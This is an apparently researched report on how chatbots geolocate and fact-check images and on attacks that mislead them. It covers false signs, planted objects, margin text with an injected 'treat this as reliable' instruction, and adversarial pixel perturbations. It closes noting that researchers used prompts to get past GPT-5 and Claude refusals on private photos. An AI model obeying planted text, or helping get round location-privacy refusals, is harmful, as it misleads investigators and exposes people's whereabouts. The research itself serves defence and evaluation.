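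### The same fake, hundreds of times

Grok's replies about one fabricated video show how much a chatbot's answers vary. In June 2025, during an earlier conflict between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated clip of a wrecked airport got more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it insisted that it was real footage of Tel Aviv's airport and challenged people to ask Grok. Grok told him that it was probably fabricated. Other users kept asking, and Grok replied 312 times in all.

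*Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), analyses those replies. Of the replies posted before other users attached a correction, 31% confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, and another 3% accepted the damage but placed it at a different airport. At various times Grok named Beirut, Gaza and Tehran as the location. It sometimes claimed that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", but the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. Grok also sometimes confirmed and denied the strike within the same minute.

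These numbers are a good reason not to read too much into a single exchange. If a chatbot endorses a fake 31% of the time, and its answers are independent, someone who asks three times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one false confirmation. Even an accurate report of only that answer will make readers think the chatbot is worse than it is. A reporter who asks once and gets a correct answer may not have a story. Published demonstrations therefore probably overstate how often chatbots fail, though nobody knows by how much.

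DFRLab did report a success. Grok answered more than 170 times that it couldn't verify a post's claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel.

### Verdicts borrowed from fact-checkers

Grok's assessments of the airport video improved once a community note, a correction that X users write and rate, appeared. Grok began citing the note almost immediately and used it 67 times as evidence that the video was fake. Finding an existing correction is useful, but it doesn't help the first person who has to check a video.

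Grok relied on professional fact-checkers in the same way in 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted three mentions of Factnameh in Grok's replies on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on 1 March. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. When users asked Grok about genuine footage from the site, it replied that the videos showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. It later said that photos of the victims' freshly dug graves were taken in Jakarta.

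Full Fact has tried to measure this dependence. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a fake picture of a broken Ryanair cabin window as real, but gave correct answers once the fact-check was online. Some errors persisted after publication. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated both before and after Full Fact explained what it was.

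Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be converted into an error rate. OpenAI also objected that the reporters had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image files. This objection is reasonable, and some of the answers suggest that a model never received the picture. When asked about a fake image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro described "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT described a car boot sale.

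Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a channel for developers. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and found that Gemini consistently debunked them. But by then Full Fact's articles were online, so the retest can't show how Gemini handles a fake that nobody has debunked.

### Tests of newer models

Many of these results come from models that have since been replaced, including o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5. WITNESS doesn't name the versions it used. Chatbots still gave conflicting answers in September 2026, when an altered photo of President Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that there was too little evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026).

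Grok's record in larger samples is mixed. *Grok, ¿esto es real?* (2026), a Spanish study by Maldita.es with the University of Jaén, put 766 queries to Grok about 46 viral items from the 2026 World Cup, and about four in ten answers were wrong. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a study of 188 posts in which the older Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%).

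In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, could tell generated images from real photos of the sort people submit in legal disputes, such as damaged cars and storm damage. They gave the models 200 real photos and 1,200 generated counterparts. The models never called a real photo fake, but they caught only 44% of the fakes. The rate varied widely by generator, from 98% for images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus to 6% for those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so someone who picks the right generator can usually deceive these models.

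People did better overall in the same test, with 65% of their judgements correct, but they were no better than chance on the images from Google's generator. Das reports similar difficulty among US adults in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*. Tan and colleagues also found that the four models tended to make the same mistakes, while people made different ones, so asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than it seems.

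*Beyond Generation* (2026) tested six models on generated faces. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate, at 78.8%, but on average the six models detected only half of the faces made with Gemini 3. They were no better at recognising images from their own company's generator, which fits ChatGPT's failure with Sora.

Newer models have done much better, at least on portraits. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 19 models 198 portraits, a third of them real, and compared the answers with those of 1,667 adults:

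| | AI images caught | Real photos called AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 2% |
| *Adults* | 85% | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, both released in July 2026, were better than people in their twenties at telling real photos from fakes, so the older demonstrations shouldn't be taken as evidence that AI models can't detect fakes. Still, Fable 5 rejected almost a quarter of the real photos as fake, and Opus 4.8, the best model in the Berkeley geolocation test, rejected most of them.

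The researchers made this test easier than an investigator's job. They told the models to choose between "real" and "AI", showed them four labelled examples first, and used pictures generated in July 2025. When they repeated the test with different examples, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once. The pictures were portraits, with no street or skyline, so the test can't show whether a model would raise doubts about a landscape when the user asks only where it is. The obvious way to find out would be to ask a model both where a fabricated image is set and whether it is real, but none of these studies did that.

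*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, using edited footage. Nine models had to explain what was false in 222 manipulated videos, each containing three to five false points, and could search the web for the originals. GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61% of the false points and fully explaining 43% of the videos.

It found 88% of the false points when an editor had put genuine footage in a false context, such as the wrong time or place, but only 14% when AI had added, removed or replaced objects in the footage. The researchers had kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro couldn't spot visually, so these figures don't show how the models would do on ordinary fakes. The gap between the two kinds of deception is more informative. Searching for the original helped a lot with footage in a false context, but much less with footage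 of a real street to which AI had added a burning car.

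## Experiments with altered signs and other visual clues

WITNESS made three changes to its photo of the Spanish flood, so its test couldn't show which change led Gemini to place it in Morocco. To find out which edits matter, researchers change one thing at a time and ask a model to locate every version, including the original. The largest experiment of this kind, SIGNPOST-Bench, altered the writing on signs and shopfronts. Others have edited plants, furniture and buildings, or left the photo unchanged and put false text beside it.

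### Why models trust written words

In a typographic attack, someone misleads a model with words in an image. Grok's mistake over the "Venice Beach" shirt was an accidental version. The first well-known target was CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. As *Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts, Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that CLIP would classify an object as whatever was handwritten on a label stuck to it. In later tests of 99 models on the SCAM benchmark, misleading text cut accuracy by 26% on average. A system called SceneTAP planned false text to suit the surrounding scene, and this text misled models even when researchers put it in a physical setting.

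The weakness probably comes from training data. According to Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, captions on the web often repeat the words visible in a picture, so models learn to rely on those words. They found that even the garbled string "J^P^N" pushed models towards the answer "Japan", as did red-and-white logos with no text. Some of the text and logos they found using one model kept up to 90% of their effect on another.

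In most of these experiments, the model had to give a label, which is either right or wrong. A wrong location guess is also off by some distance in some direction, so researchers can check whether a false sign moved the guess towards the place it names.

### Five versions of each scene

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, collected 5,111 scenes with legible text from two sets of geotagged web photos, Google Street View and the Chinese service Baidu Street View. They prepared five versions of each:

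- the original
- one with the selected text removed
- one with compatible text, which would be plausible in the same region or language
- one with unrelated text, in a different language or script and with no particular place in mind
- one with conflicting text, which names a real place on another continent

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite selected up to three pieces of text in each photo and wrote the replacements. An image editor from Alibaba's Qwen family then made the changes. It worked from the original photo each time, so damage from one edit couldn't carry over into the next.

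The researchers checked 120 of the edited images by eye. On average, they rated the new text 4.0 out of 5 for naturalness and the damage to the rest of the scene 1.14, where 1 means none. They could read all of the replacement text in 87.5% of the images and part of it in the others. They did not check the versions with text removed, which most of the comparisons depend on.

They then showed all 25,555 images to 20 models from seven companies. They asked only for coordinates, without step-by-step reasoning, and told the models not to refuse.

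### Measuring the damage

Li and colleagues used four measures. The first scores a guess by its distance d from the true place, in kilometres:

accuracy score = 100 × e^(−0.005d)

A perfect guess scores 100, a guess 139 km off scores 50, and a guess 1,000 km off scores less than 1. This is much stricter than the GeoGuessr formula, which still gives most of the points for a guess 200 km off.

The text bias score is the extra error that comes with the new text, compared with the same scene without text:

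text bias score = (distance from the guess with edited text to the true place) − (distance from the guess with text removed to the true place)

The other two measures concern the place named by the conflicting text, which the researchers call the trap. The trap-fit rate is the share of guesses that land less than 50 km from it. Trap distance reduction measures whether the false text pulled the guess closer:

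trap distance reduction = (distance from the guess with text removed to the trap) − (distance from the guess with conflicting text to the trap)

Suppose, with invented distances, that a photo's true location is 6,000 km from the place on the false sign. Two models give the same guesses for the first two versions but react differently to the false sign:

| Version | Distance to true place | Distance to trap | Accuracy score |
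|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 km | – | 90.5 |
| Text removed | 200 km | 5,900 km | 36.8 |
| Conflicting text, model A | 5,980 km | 30 km | 0.0 |
| Conflicting text, model B | 1,200 km | 5,000 km | 0.2 |

Both models score about zero with the false sign, but only model A's guess matched the location the sign suggested. Model A has a text bias score of 5,780 km and a trap distance reduction of 5,870 km, and its guess counts towards the trap-fit rate. Model B has a text bias score of 1,000 km and a trap distance reduction of 900 km, and its guess doesn't count towards the rate.

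### What false text did to the guesses

All 20 models were less accurate on photos with conflicting text than on the originals. The median error across all models rose from 282 km to 1,347 km. The share of guesses within 25 km of the true place fell from 34.9% to 20.6%, and the share more than 2,500 km off rose from 11.7% to 31.7%.

The other versions show where the damage came from. These are averages over the 20 models:

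| Version | Accuracy score | Change in error against text removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 47.1 | – |
| Compatible text | 44.4 | −379 km |
| Text removed | 37.7 | 0 |
| Unrelated text | 30.7 | +959 km |
| Conflicting text | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

Removing the true text accounted for more than half of the fall from 47.1 to 29.9, and adding false text accounted for the other 8 points. The headline figure, a nearly fivefold rise in median error, therefore combines two effects, and a deceiver who paints false text over a real sign produces both.

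Unrelated text reduced accuracy almost as much as the name of a place on another continent did. The text wasn't quite neutral, since its foreign script is itself a clue. Still, someone who only wants the model to fail doesn't need to choose a false location.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how closely the original text identified a place. Compared with no text, true text raised the score by about 4 points when it was portable, such as a global brand name, and by 14 when it named a street, a district or a unique business. Replacing portable text with a conflicting place name cut the score by 25%, and replacing place-specific text cut it by 42%.

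### Missing the true place and finding the false one

Only about a third of the false signs named something the researchers could find on a map. For those signs, between 6.5% and 20.1% of a model's guesses fell within 50 km of the false location, with an average of 13%. (Li and colleagues report 1,732 such scenes, but their percentages for the four photo sets only work out as fractions of about 700.) Widening the radius to 500 km made little difference for the two models they checked.

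With conflicting text, 68% of all guesses missed the true place by more than 200 km. Misses this large were far more common than guesses that landed in the town the false text pointed to. Part of this gap is not due to the false signs, because half the guesses were already that far off with the original text.

For every model, the false signs moved guesses closer to the trap on average, by 343 to 1,926 km. But only 45% to 61% of guesses moved closer at all, depending on the model, and the median shift was under 30 km for most models. A false sign usually moves a guess little or no closer to the trap, but occasionally moves it across the world.

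Altered text occasionally causes very large errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash placed one web photo within 2 km of its true location when the text was removed. When the text was replaced with a welcome to the port of Marseille, the model answered Marseille, 9,575 km away, and nine other models also guessed locations near that city. In another scene, changing "Lonsdale St" to "Rue de Rivoli" moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's guess to Paris, 16,771 km from the true location.

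The results also varied widely by kind of photo. In one of the two sets of web photos, 14% to 36% of guesses landed near the trap, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 15% in Google Street View scenes. Pictures that people post online look more like the first group, so the overall average may understate the risk to an investigator.

### Accurate models are not always robust ones

| Model | Score, original | Score, conflicting text | Guesses near the trap |
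|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.0 | 39.0 | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.2 | 40.2 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 37.0 | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.8 | 25.5 | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 25.9 | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.9 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
| Grok 4 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 19.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5 | 12.8 | 20.1% |

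Models that do better on unaltered photos mostly do better on altered ones too, but there are clear exceptions. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro was nearly as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro on the originals, but its guesses fell near the false location twice as often. The larger of the two Qwen models beat the smaller one on the originals but did worse on the photos with conflicting text. A newsroom that chooses its model with a test like Bellingcat's, which uses genuine photos, could end up with one that is unusually easy to mislead.

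Li and colleagues suggest that models learn place names thoroughly from text during training, so that an explicit name outweighs vaguer visual evidence, but they didn't test this explanation.

### Removing a clue and adding one

Replacing a sign both removes a true clue and adds a false one. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *GeoCloak*. They built GeoCloak to protect people who share photos.

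One of the researchers' photos shows a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio. A model located it correctly and gave the Tiffany & Co. and Gucci shopfronts as its main evidence. When the researchers removed the Tiffany shopfront, the model gave the same answer but cited other details. When they added a plaque naming José Martí, the model wrongly answered Coral Gables, Florida, and changed its explanation to a coherent argument for that city.

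GeoCloak automates such edits. OpenAI's o3 lists the clues in a photo, and the system picks one that is small and informative. An image editor then makes three versions, in which it removes the clue, replaces it or adds a new one. Finally, o3 locates each version, and the system keeps the one that moved o3's guess farthest. On 172 photos in the style of social media posts, o3 itself gave these results:

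| Edit | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 28.6% |
| White patch over the clue | 95.5% | 25.4% |
| Clue removed | 95.6% | 22.1% |
| Clue replaced | 75.9% | 15.4% |
| False clue added | 71.4% | 13.2% |
| Most effective of the last three | 72.2% | 9.4% |

Removing the best clue had almost no effect on guesses of the country and only a modest effect on guesses of the city. Adding a false clue had a much larger effect, even though it could leave the true clues in place.

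The researchers then gave the selected images to seven models that had played no part in making them. They also compared GeoCloak with random noise and with M-Attack, a pixel attack that computes small changes across the whole image. Each cell gives the percentage of photos for which the model named the right country, then the right city:

| Model | No change | Random (Gaussian) noise | Pixel attack | GeoCloak |
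|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98 / 29 | 97 / 33 | 92 / 8 | 72 / 9 |
| GPT-5 | 99 / 32 | 99 / 31 | 92 / 9 | 83 / 9 |
| GPT-4o | 82 / 15 | 83 / 9 | 61 / 2 | 47 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 / 45 | 97 / 39 | 84 / 10 | 66 / 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89 / 21 | 57 / 12 | 72 / 4 | 39 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 / 15 | 31 / 11 | 20 / – | 14 / 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88 / 17 | 89 / 14 | 51 / 2 | 50 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 48 / 13 | 43 / 12 | 20 / – | 10 / 1 |

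Random noise had little effect on most models. The pixel attack hid the city about as well as GeoCloak, but GeoCloak hid the country better. Some of the pixel attack's success may come from lost detail. In Xu and colleagues' example, the original image is 2,048 by 1,536 pixels and the attacked image is 224 pixels square. Shrinking a photo that much would make most signs illegible even without the attack.

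GeoCloak's edits are also harder for people to see. Twenty volunteers judged 85% of its images to be natural photographs, compared with 98% of the originals, 31% of the noisy images and 2% of those from the pixel attack. The volunteers saw each image on its own and had no reason to look up what it showed, so an investigator might well notice more.

GeoCloak keeps whichever edit moves a model's guess farthest, regardless of where the new guess is, so these results don't show how often an edit could make the model guess a particular town.

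### False clues that support each other

Other details in a photo can contradict a single false sign. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes GeoShift, a system designed to reduce such contradictions. GeoShift first looks for a distant place that shares the photo's climate, terrain and type of streets. It then edits about three details on average so that they all point there. In a picture of a tall ship in San Diego, it changed the ship's name, the flag and the lettering to suit Sydney, and added a faint watermark with Sydney's name. The model tested then placed the ship in Sydney.

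Researchers tested GeoShift on 525 ordinary photos without famous landmarks. Before any edits, GPT-5-mini placed 48% of them within 25 km of their true location. Removing the revealing clues lowered this only to 44%. Asking an image generator to make the photo look like the false place, without a plan for which details to change, lowered it to 34% and visibly distorted the picture. GeoShift's coordinated edits lowered it to 9%.

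The clues don't have to be written. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a different system that is also called *GeoCloak*, and it changes objects, plants and building styles as well as signs. When it added a small saguaro cactus to a rocky landscape in Namibia, the guess moved to Tucson, Arizona. In a photo from Rabat, Morocco, a French licence plate only moved the guess to Casablanca. A European sofa in place of a Moroccan one then moved it to Oran, in Algeria. (These guesses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that planned the edits.)

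This system edits each photo for up to 20 rounds, stopping once Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer names the right country. Across 11 combinations of model and method, the share of photos placed in the right city fell from 41% to 10%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that guided the edits, it fell from 51% to 14%. Many of the images also contained computed pixel changes, but these added little. On one photo set, the edits alone reduced accuracy from 24% to 5%, and the full system reduced it to 4%.

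Wu and colleagues also found that when the system hid the city but not the country, its most common final step was erasing an object. Identifying a city often depends on one street sign or house number. To hide the country, the system more often had to replace text. Evidence about the country is spread through the whole scene, which may be why removing one clue had so little effect on o3's country guesses in the other GeoCloak experiment.

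A deceiver could work in the same way, by editing a photo and checking it against a public chatbot until the answer changes.

### False text outside the picture

In *Beyond Pixels*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) left the photo unchanged but added a margin with text giving a false location. Their method, GeoSTA, starts by choosing a false country that resembles the real one. This choice matters a lot. For a photo of a Gothic church in New Zealand, o3 answered Australia when the margin named Australia, but still answered New Zealand when the margin named Egypt.

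GeoSTA then adds an instruction to treat the claim as reliable, which makes the method partly a prompt injection. It also adds an explanation for visual details that conflict with the claim. For a photo of Big Ben, text in the margin described the tower as a replica in the United States, and GPT-4o accepted this.

The researchers asked five models to name the country in photos of 50 famous landmarks, each in a different country. When the margin contained only a plausible false country, the models answered wrongly 6% to 66% of the time. With all three elements, the error rate was 92% to 100%. The wrong answer was nearly always the country named in the margin, so false text reliably steered the models in this setting.

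On two other photo sets, GeoSTA succeeded at least 97% of the time, but those figures are less reliable. Some of the photos had no recorded location, so the researchers treated GPT-4o's guess as the correct answer. The other models were counted as failing on 11% to 35% of these photos even before anyone added text, in some cases perhaps because GPT-4o was wrong.

Anyone would notice the margin, and cropping it off restores the original photo exactly. The text in the margin still misled the models when a notice before it described it as anti-AI padding that readers could skip. The practical risk for investigators probably lies in material that already has writing around it, such as a screenshot of a post with its caption. WITNESS's "Gaza Border" label on generated footage worked in much the same way.

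### Warning the model

An obvious defence is to tell the model that the text might be false. Li and colleagues tried this on two of the SIGNPOST-Bench models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had done better than most, and GPT-4o mini, which had done worse. They first asked each model to list the visual and written evidence and say whether the two conflicted. Then they used a different prompt that warned about such conflicts. The table compares the results with those for the plain question, all on photos with conflicting text:

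| | Plain question | Asked to compare evidence | Warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy score | 36.9 | 38.3 | 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, conflicts reported | – | 14% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini, accuracy score | 20.4 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, conflicts reported | – | 33% | 19% |

The warning made Gemini report far more conflicts, but its guesses hardly improved. On the Baidu scenes it reported a conflict 59% of the time, and its accuracy score was 20, compared with 28 when it was only asked to compare the evidence. GPT-4o mini reported fewer conflicts after the warning and did slightly worse than on the plain question.

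Testing the warning on a single photo could give the false impression that it worked. In a street scene from Virginia, the researchers had changed the lettering to "Bondi Removals" and "Tata Motors". Gemini first answered Sydney, 15,738 km away. After the warning, it relied on the architecture and traffic instead, and its guess was 5.5 km off.

Other teams found small to moderate gains. Wu and colleagues told five models to discard clues that looked manipulated or inconsistent. On edited photos, the share placed in the right city rose from 11% to 16%, still far below the 43% on the originals. On untouched photos, the same instruction lowered accuracy by about 2 points because the models sometimes discarded genuine clues. Shi and colleagues got a better result by asking Gemini 3 Flash to drop conflicting clues. It placed 32% of the edited photos within 200 km, up from 22%, compared with 79%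 of the originals. Qraitem and colleagues described the misleading text and logos in the prompt, which reduced the success of these attacks by up to 15%.

A blunter defense is to tell the model to ignore all text in the image. Against the misleading text in GeoSTA's margins, this cut the attack's success rate on famous landmarks from 98% to 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 92% to 56% for o3. GPT-4o was still wrong 92% of the time. The instruction also makes models less accurate on unaltered photos, because real signs are among their best clues. In SIGNPOST-Bench, removing the text lowered the average accuracy score by 9 points.

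Detecting a conflict between clues sometimes helps a model locate an edited photo. Shi and colleagues read the reasoning for edited photos that a model had still located precisely. In 65% of these cases, the reasoning explicitly identified the conflict and rejected the false clues. In the other 35%, something in the scene was too distinctive to edit away.

### Reasoning, web search and maps

SIGNPOST-Bench asked models only for coordinates, which is a harsh test. A model that can reason about the clues and look things up might recognize a false sign.

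So far, reasoning and web search haven't been enough to keep models from being misled by edited photos. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the models first listed the clues, then worked from the country down to the street using web searches, and were told to resolve contradictions. Gemini 3 Flash's median error still rose from 9 km on the original photos to 1,156 km on the edited ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GeoVista, which also searches the web, named the right city for 35% of the originals and 11% of the edited photos. GeoSeer, the commercial service in Bellingcat's test, fell from 31% to 6% on one of the photo sets.

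Web search can make a false sign more misleading. *REVERSE* (2026) describes a geolocation agent whose rules send legible text straight to a web search, so false text will point the search to the wrong place from the start. Text search can also reduce accuracy on ordinary photos. *LocationAgent* (2026) reports that an agent that could search only with words, and had to base its answer on what it found, named the right city less often than the same model without tools. Searching with the image worked better.

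Maps are more promising, because they let a model check a clue instead of only looking up its name. If a sign reads "Rue de Rivoli", a model could compare the road's width, the buildings and the next junction with those of the real street in Paris. The agent in *Thinking with Map* (2026) can retrieve street maps and satellite images, and the one in *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026) requests map context when clues conflict. But the experiments with planted clues described here didn't test whether a model with such tools would catch a false sign. They also didn't include Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Fable models, which were among the best in Bellingcat's October test, so the strongest models now in use may have lower error rates than those above.

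## Experiments with altered pixels

An adversarial perturbation changes the colours of a photo's pixels by amounts that people barely notice, if at all, so it is harder to see than a planted cactus or a false street sign. In experiments, such changes have made models much worse at naming the right street or city. There is far less evidence that they can make a chatbot name a particular wrong town.

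### How tiny changes add up

To a computer, a photo is a list of numbers. A picture 640 pixels wide and 640 pixels high has three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255, which makes about 1.2 million numbers. An image encoder, the part of a vision-language model that processes pictures, turns these numbers into a much shorter list called features. Photos with similar content get similar features. The model uses the features to produce its answer, so the answer changes if an attacker shifts them far enough.

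Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GeoShield*, write the attacker's problem like this, for a photo I that someone took at location G:

maximise d( f(I + δ), G ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f is the model, δ is the list of changes to the colour values, and d is the distance between the model's guess and the true location. The attacker looks for the changes that move the guess as far as possible from the true location, but no colour value may change by more than ε, the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

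This is an untargeted attack, in which the attacker accepts any wrong place. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a false place T and instead minimises the distance between the guess and T.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing any colour value by one step in the right direction raises a model's score for "Canada" by 0.00001. If the attacker moves all 1.2 million values eight steps in the right direction, the score rises by nearly 100. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically changes by less than 0.1. In Liu and colleagues' test, random noise had almost no effect on GPT-4o, which placed 73.4% of the original photos and 73.2% of the noisy ones within 750 km of the true location.

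In a real model, whether to raise or lower a pixel's value depends on the values of all the others. The attacker therefore computes the direction for each pixel, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats.

### Attacking a model that nobody outside can inspect

To compute those directions, an attacker needs access to the model's internals, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish. Attackers usually target open models and hope the attack transfers, meaning that the same changes also mislead the closed model. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) describes a strict version of this setting, in which the attacker never sends the closed model a question.

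The open stand-ins are often versions of CLIP, the model that matches pictures to descriptions. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a photo J from the false location and solves a different problem:

maximise the sum over all encoders E of similarity( E(I + δ), E(J) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Transfer probably works because models trained on similar pictures learn to pick out similar features. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder will fail on other models. Fooling several encoders at once makes it more likely that the change exploits something they share with the closed model. Liu and colleagues report that using several encoders improves transfer a lot, as does randomly cropping the picture at each step.

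Even so, how well an attack transfers to other models depends heavily on how much it may change each pixel. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a targeted attack, unrelated to geolocation, on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the attack succeeded 4% of the time when the limit was 4/255 of the pixel range, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. A limit of 32/255 is well above what researchers usually treat as invisible.

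How well these attacks work also depends on the model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), an altered photo led one small open model to describe a military tank as an ambulance. Another, Phi-3.5-Vision, gave the attacker's chosen answer only about 2% of the time, no matter how large the changes were.

### GeoShield

Liu and colleagues designed GeoShield to hide where a photo was taken without changing what else a model reports about it. It has three modules:

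- The first separates geographic content from everything else. GPT-4o describes the photo without mentioning anything that reveals the location, and an encoder turns this description into features. Subtracting these from the photo's own features leaves a rough estimate of the geographic part.
- The second finds revealing details. A model names them ("TV tower", for example), and an object detector locates them in the picture.
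- The third works on the whole picture and on small patches of it at the same time. Changes computed for a small image lose much of their effect when someone enlarges them to fit a big one.

GeoShield then searches for pixel changes that make the photo's features less like the geographic part and the revealing details, and more like the neutral description. The first module mattered most. GPT-4o's average error was 7,564 km with all three modules and 4,481 km without the first.

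The main test used 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries, with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the percentage of guesses within each distance of the true place, before and after the changes:

| Model | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 → 2.9 | 73.4 → 17.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2 → 3.6 | 78.0 → 20.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.0 → 1.1 | 57.8 → 12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 21.9 → 13.0 | 79.2 → 59.1 |

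Gemini was much less affected than the other models. On about 3,000 web photos from the Im2GPS3k dataset, GeoShield cut the share of Gemini's guesses within 25 km of the true location from 45.5% to 25.4%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results in *Hiding in Plain Sight* when they ran GeoShield on Street View scenes with the same budget. GPT-4.1 placed 78% of the original photos within 750 km, just as in Liu and colleagues' test, but it placed 60% of the altered photos that close, compared with 21% in the earlier test. GPT-5 fell from 80% to 57%. Wang and colleagues note that GeoShield works less well against newer models with stronger reasoning, but this can't explain the gap for GPT-4.1, which both teams tested. Image size might explain it, since Liu and colleagues shrank their photos to 640 by 640 pixels. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the large drops in the table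 are best treated as an upper estimate.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Hierarchical Reasoning*, found a similar limit with ReasonBreak, another untargeted attack, even at double the budget. They counted only photos that a model had located correctly before the changes. GPT-5 lost 33% of its correct answers at neighbourhood level, but only 8% at state level. On two photos, all seven models still found the right location. Both contained text naming the place, and the changes were too faint to make it unreadable.

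### Steering a locator to a chosen place

*Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips* (Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari, 2026) describes how altering pixels made geolocation models place photos in locations the researchers chose. The main target was GeoCLIP, the specialised model that Bellingcat included in its 2026 test.

GeoCLIP compares a photo's features with those it has for a long list of coordinates and returns the best match. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't reason about clues or search the web. To mislead it, an attacker only has to make one wrong set of coordinates on the list score highest.

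The simplest approach is to push the photo's features straight towards the chosen entry. This search can stall at a point where no small change helps, because places that look alike may be thousands of kilometres apart. The RoadTrip Attack goes through intermediate locations instead. It picks several random locations in a circle around the destination, computes pixel changes towards each, and checks where GeoCLIP places each altered photo. It keeps the few versions placed nearest the destination and repeats the process from there, using a smaller circle as the remaining distance shrinks. If the photo is from Italy and the destination is Peru, GeoCLIP might first place it in Spain, then in Mexico.

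Niccoli and colleagues chose destinations at least 2,500 km from the true location. At a budget of only 2/255, GeoCLIP placed 93% of the Im2GPS3k photos within a kilometre of the destination, compared with 72% for the direct approach. At 4/255, the figures were 99% and 97%. GeoCLIP chooses from a fixed list that included the destination, so getting within a kilometre is less impressive than it sounds. Detours alone don't explain the improvement, because when they used evenly spaced stops between the true location and the destination, only 32% of the photos were placed at the destination.

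For these results, the attackers had full access to GeoCLIP. Niccoli and colleagues then tested the same altered photos on Img2Loc and G3, two systems they hadn't used to compute the changes. Both systems retrieve similar places and use a vision-language model to weigh them. With a budget of 2/255, Img2Loc placed 8% of the altered photos within 25 km of the true location and G3 placed 3%. After GeoShield's changes, the figures were 24% and 33%. So the attack transferred, at least in hiding the true location. The researchers didn't report how many photos the systems placed at the chosen destination, because GeoShield has no destination to compare with. They also didn't test a general-purpose chatbot.

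### Changes made inside an image generator

Wang and colleagues' own method uses a diffusion model rather than adjusting pixels directly. A diffusion model is a kind of image generator that starts with a noisy picture and removes the noise step by step. The method adds noise to the photo, then uses the generator to rebuild it. At each step, GeoCLIP compares the half-finished picture with a false location, and the method slightly adjusts the generator's internal representation to make the two more similar. Other terms in the calculation keep edges sharp and surfaces smooth.

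The researchers tested five commercial models on DoxBench, a set of everyday photos from California. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to give locations, so the researchers used prompts designed to get around this. These are the results for photos of private places with people in them:

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km | Within 200 km |
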